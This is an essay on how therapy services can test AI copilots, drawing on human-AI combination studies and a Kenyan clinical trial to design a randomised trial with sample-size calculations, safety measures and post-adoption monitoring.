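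*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a breast-screening trial that offers good evidence about saved time. Researchers in Sweden randomised more than 105,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support, which cut the work of reading the images by 44%. They also counted the cancers found between screening rounds, which can include cancers that a careless reader missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the reduced workload did not lead to more such cancers. A therapy service that praises its copilot for saving time needs a comparable count of what its psychologists miss.

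### The psychologist, the copilot and the two together

Suppose a psychologist predicts which of 100 clients will drop out. She is right about 70 of them on her own and 73 with a copilot, but the copilot alone is right about 80. The copilot has helped her, but when she overruled it, she was wrong more often than right. Comparing only her own two scores would not reveal this. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* therefore recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, and then measuring outcomes where they are relevant.

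*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and few involved language models. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The first figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that journals favoured studies in which AI helped people.

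The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software. If so, a psychologist is likely to add most where she knows things the copilot doesn't, such as what a client meant by a joke, and least where a tested model forecasts better than she does.

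The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between fixed options but gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. This gives some reason to expect copilots to help more with drafting than with recommendations, provided that researchers count a draft's omissions as well as rating its style.

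Two trials tested GPT-4 with physicians. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 US physicians six written cases to diagnose, with or without the model. GPT-4 made almost no difference to their scores, although it did much better alone than either group. The researchers had refined the instructions for the test of GPT-4 alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) asked 92 physicians what to do next in five cases. Those who used GPT-4 scored higher but took about two minutes longer per case. The scoring rewarded good answers without penalising bad ones, which favours long lists.

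The table compares these trials with two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, which used the same screen design and an AI of the same accuracy.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosing written cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Planning care in written cases (GPT-4) | 36% | 43% | 44% |

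The problem persists with models newer than GPT-4. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who used GPT-5.4 improved modestly but still scored below the best models working alone. They averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their answers. If they had adopted every suggestion, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model, so each set of answers evidently contained good points that the other lacked.

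*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of generative AI, found the same overall pattern as Vaccaro and colleagues in an almost entirely different set of studies. Results were better when people and AI divided the work. Software agents choose the studies, extract the numbers and keep the meta-analysis up to date, so someone should check a sample of their work before relying on the estimates. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues explain that they built a more collaborative version of GPT-4 because of Goh's diagnostic trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians who used this version still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

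*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is closer to clinical practice because physicians had to conduct the consultations themselves. Their first three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without.

None of these studies tested psychotherapy. In most of them, the model working alone was given a case summary that a person had written. A psychologist has to obtain that information first, often from someone who is reluctant to give it, so a high score for the model alone doesn't mean it could do her job.

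A service can test a copilot's predictions without letting it treat anyone. The psychologist records her own estimate of each client's risk of dropping out. The software keeps its estimate hidden until she has done so, then shows it to her, and she records a final figure. Six months later, the service compares all three estimates with whether the client dropped out. Treatment recommendations are harder to test this way, because each client receives only one treatment. Hiding estimates is also a problem when the risk is suicide. A client might make an attempt after the software stored a very high estimate that no clinician read, and the service would have withheld a warning for the sake of an experiment. To avoid this, the service should test suicide-risk predictions on old records or have a clinician outside the study watch the scores.

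### A trial that a service could run

A large therapy service, or several small ones together, could test whether a copilot that drafts notes, summarises records and suggests next steps improves care. All therapists in the test should have the same questionnaires, progress dashboard and risk checklist, but only one group should have the copilot. Otherwise, improvements due to these other tools may be attributed to the AI. The Kenyan clinics had earlier used a fixed-rule system without AI. According to Korom and colleagues, that system and other improvements made at the same time raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year.

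The researchers should randomise therapists rather than clients, because a therapist who has learned from the copilot to ask about medication will keep asking when seeing clients without it. This problem may have blurred the results in Trier. Randomising therapists separately within each clinic would avoid the imbalance in the Kenyan trial. At one clinic there, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with AI Consult and 401 saw clinicians without it, while other clinics had the opposite imbalance. This is probably why the raw and adjusted results pointed in different directions. Staff who allocate clients should not know which therapists have the copilot, because they may send those therapists the more complicated cases.

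The main outcome could be reliable improvement, meaning a fall in symptoms too large to be explained by measurement error. For clients with depression, that might be a drop of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 six months after starting. The count must include people who left early. A second outcome should be daily functioning, measured for example with the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which has five questions about work, home and relationships. Researchers who don't know which group a client is in should collect both measures by phone.

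Researchers testing these copilots should not leave the judging to a language model. GPT-4.1's ratings of the Kenyan records showed 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer.

The trial also needs safeguards, because average improvement can hide harm:

- Deterioration, such as a rise of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9.
- Dropout, with the client's reason where she is willing to give one.
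- Missed risk. Reviewers listen to a random sample of sessions from both groups and count remarks about suicide, self-harm or violence that the therapist neither followed up nor recorded.
- Alliance, the quality of the working relationship, which clients rate on a short questionnaire early and midway through therapy. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes it as among the strongest predictors of outcome, so a fall could give early warning.
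- Differences between groups of clients, including those who speak a second language in therapy.

Recording sessions in both groups allows a fair comparison of missed risk, but it also removes a difference between the groups that may be worth testing. Ekstrom points out that a scribe can affect care through the presence of a recording device as well as through the draft. Recording only a few sessions with each therapist in the comparison group would be a reasonable compromise.

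Therapists in both groups should also keep a time diary for a few weeks, covering notes, checking, appointments, supervision and evening work. Managers should keep caseloads equal during the trial. If therapists with a copilot take on two extra clients a week, poorer results might come from overwork rather than the software. If the service wants the copilot so that it can treat more people, it should test that openly by letting caseloads rise, counting how many more people it treats, and deciding beforehand how large a loss in recovery it would accept.

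The researchers should enter the plan and its main outcome in a public trial registry before recruiting anyone, so that they can't later promote whichever result looks best. They should also search registries, since another service may already be testing the same product. Jain and colleagues screened 469 registry records for their review of primary care and found no eligible published evaluation among them.

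### How many clients and therapists

Suppose half of the service's clients improve reliably, and a rise to 57% would justify the cost of the copilot. Seven points is about what stratified care achieved in England. The number of clients needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.57. The figure 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It reflects the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The sum is 7.84 × (0.2500 + 0.2451) / 0.0049, or about 792 clients per group. Detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many.

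This formula treats clients as independent, but clients of the same therapist tend to have similar results because some therapists are better than others. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between therapists. If it is 0.05 and each therapist contributes 20 clients, the sample has to grow by the design effect:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

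The trial then needs about 1,545 clients per group, which rounds up to 78 therapists. The two groups together need 156 therapists and 3,120 clients, before allowing for missing scores.

| Intraclass correlation | Clients per therapist | Therapists per group | Clients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | 48 | 960 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 78 | 1,560 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 59 | 2,360 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 115 | 2,300 |

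The 0.05 is an assumption, and a service should replace it with an estimate from its own records. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. Therapists probably influence their clients' results more than those clinicians did, because they see clients for months rather than for a single eleven-minute visit.

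Adding clients is a poor substitute for adding therapists. Doubling each therapist's clients from 20 to 40 reduces the number of therapists needed by only a quarter. If the correlation between outcomes of clients who share a therapist is 0.05, a trial with fewer than about 40 therapists per group can't reach 80% power, however many clients each therapist treats.

A service with 30 therapists, 15 in each group, could reliably detect only a rise from 50% to about 66%. Few additions to an established therapy produce a rise that large. If such a service ran the trial alone and found no significant difference, it would learn very little, so it should run the trial jointly with other services.

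Even the full trial would be too small to compare rates of rare harms. If 10% of clients normally deteriorate, the trial could reliably detect a rise to about 15% but not to 12%. If 0.5% attempt suicide within a year, each group would have about eight attempts, far too few to compare. The Kenyan researchers calculated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions. The therapy trial should therefore count missed risk in recorded sessions, which is more common than suicide attempts and occurs earlier.

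An independent safety board should still review every serious incident. In the Kenyan trial, researchers had to report serious events to its safety board within 48 hours. The board first reviewed safety after 1,000 patients had joined, and it could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial.

### When the model changes during the trial

A trial of this size could take two years, and the vendor may want to replace the language model several times in that period. The simplest solution is a contract that requires the same version throughout. Agweyu and colleagues used one release of GPT-4o with fixed settings and recorded each version of its instructions. But the model's supplier may withdraw it, and dangerous faults should be fixed even if this disrupts the trial.

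The trial plan should define which changes to the copilot count as major. A spelling correction in a menu only needs to be logged. A new model, new instructions or a new feature should first be tested on a fixed set of cases, including some with a missing medication or an ambiguous remark about suicide. If it passes, every therapist in the copilot group should switch to the new version on the same day.

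If the copilot changes during the trial, the researchers should keep the original groups and include all clients in the main analysis. The comparison remains fair because both groups are treated over the same months, but the result covers both versions of the copilot. The researchers can also report results from before and after the change separately, with less confidence. If the change came halfway through, when each therapist had treated ten clients, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 8 or 9 points in either half.

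Improving the product during a study makes it harder to tell what caused the results. The Kenyan clinics revised AI Consult during an induction period, and its effect was larger afterwards. But managers had also started coaching clinicians to use it, so the increase can't all be attributed to the better software. A therapy service should use a pilot to adjust the tool and the training, and start counting outcomes only when both are stable.

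By the time the results appear, the version tested may no longer be on sale. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their findings as a benchmark for a particular time. Better scores on the test cases provide only the lowest level of evidence for a newer model. If the trial showed a benefit, the service might reasonably adopt the new version, but it should watch for signs that the benefit has disappeared.

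### What to monitor after adoption

The Society's work group advises evaluating a tool before it becomes part of routine practice, because declining a tool is far easier than removing it later. Regular monitoring makes removal a little easier, since it gives the service evidence if the tool stops working.

The number of overrides means little unless someone reviews some of the cases. The Kenyan panel considered clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified 72% of the time, apparently in large part because the clinicians had ignored sound advice. A low override rate could mean that psychologists accept everything. A fall in alerts is ambiguous too. In Korom's study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which the researchers took as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes that triggered the alerts.

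Error reports include only the errors that someone noticed. When the Kenyan company audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult, it found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a larger review, apparently of the same version, in which physicians examined 1,469 records. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. If 7.8% was the true rate, an audit of 100 cases would almost certainly find some, so the two teams probably used different standards. A therapy service should define a serious error before its audits begin, and have people outside the project carry out some of them.

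Drift can go unnoticed because the software looks the same while its accuracy falls. The service could run the fixed test cases every month and after each update, and compare its dropout predictions with actual dropout every quarter. It needs both checks because the test cases would reveal a change in the model but not in the clients. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the example of a sepsis model already in use in hospitals. When outside researchers tested it, its AUC was 0.63, not far above chance.

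Results for each group of clients take longer to judge. If 20 of 40 Spanish-speaking clients improve, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The service may need to combine several years of outcomes, or data from several clinics. It can learn sooner from notes, because each client has many of them. Ekstrom suggests checking an AI scribe in stages, first for transcription errors by language and accent, then for remarks attributed to the wrong speaker, and then for omissions from the note. She also recommends sampling more sessions that involve an interpreter or a second language.

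The service should write its stopping rules before it sees any results, when it has less reason to excuse a bad month. For example, it might audit 200 signed notes a month and expect serious errors in 3%, or six notes. It could agree to suspend drafting if an audit finds serious errors in 12 or more. If the error rate stayed at 3%, the audit would still reach 12 by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate doubled, the audit would have a slightly better than even chance of reaching 12 in the first month, and about a 90% chance of doing so at least once within three months.

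Some errors should lead to suspension after a single occurrence. If a copilot's note says a client denied suicidal thoughts when the client did not, and the psychologist signs it, the service should switch off that feature until someone has found the cause. The rules should name a person who can do this without the vendor's permission. The clinic also needs to leave enough free time between appointments for psychologists to write their own notes the next morning, or managers will hesitate to use the rule.
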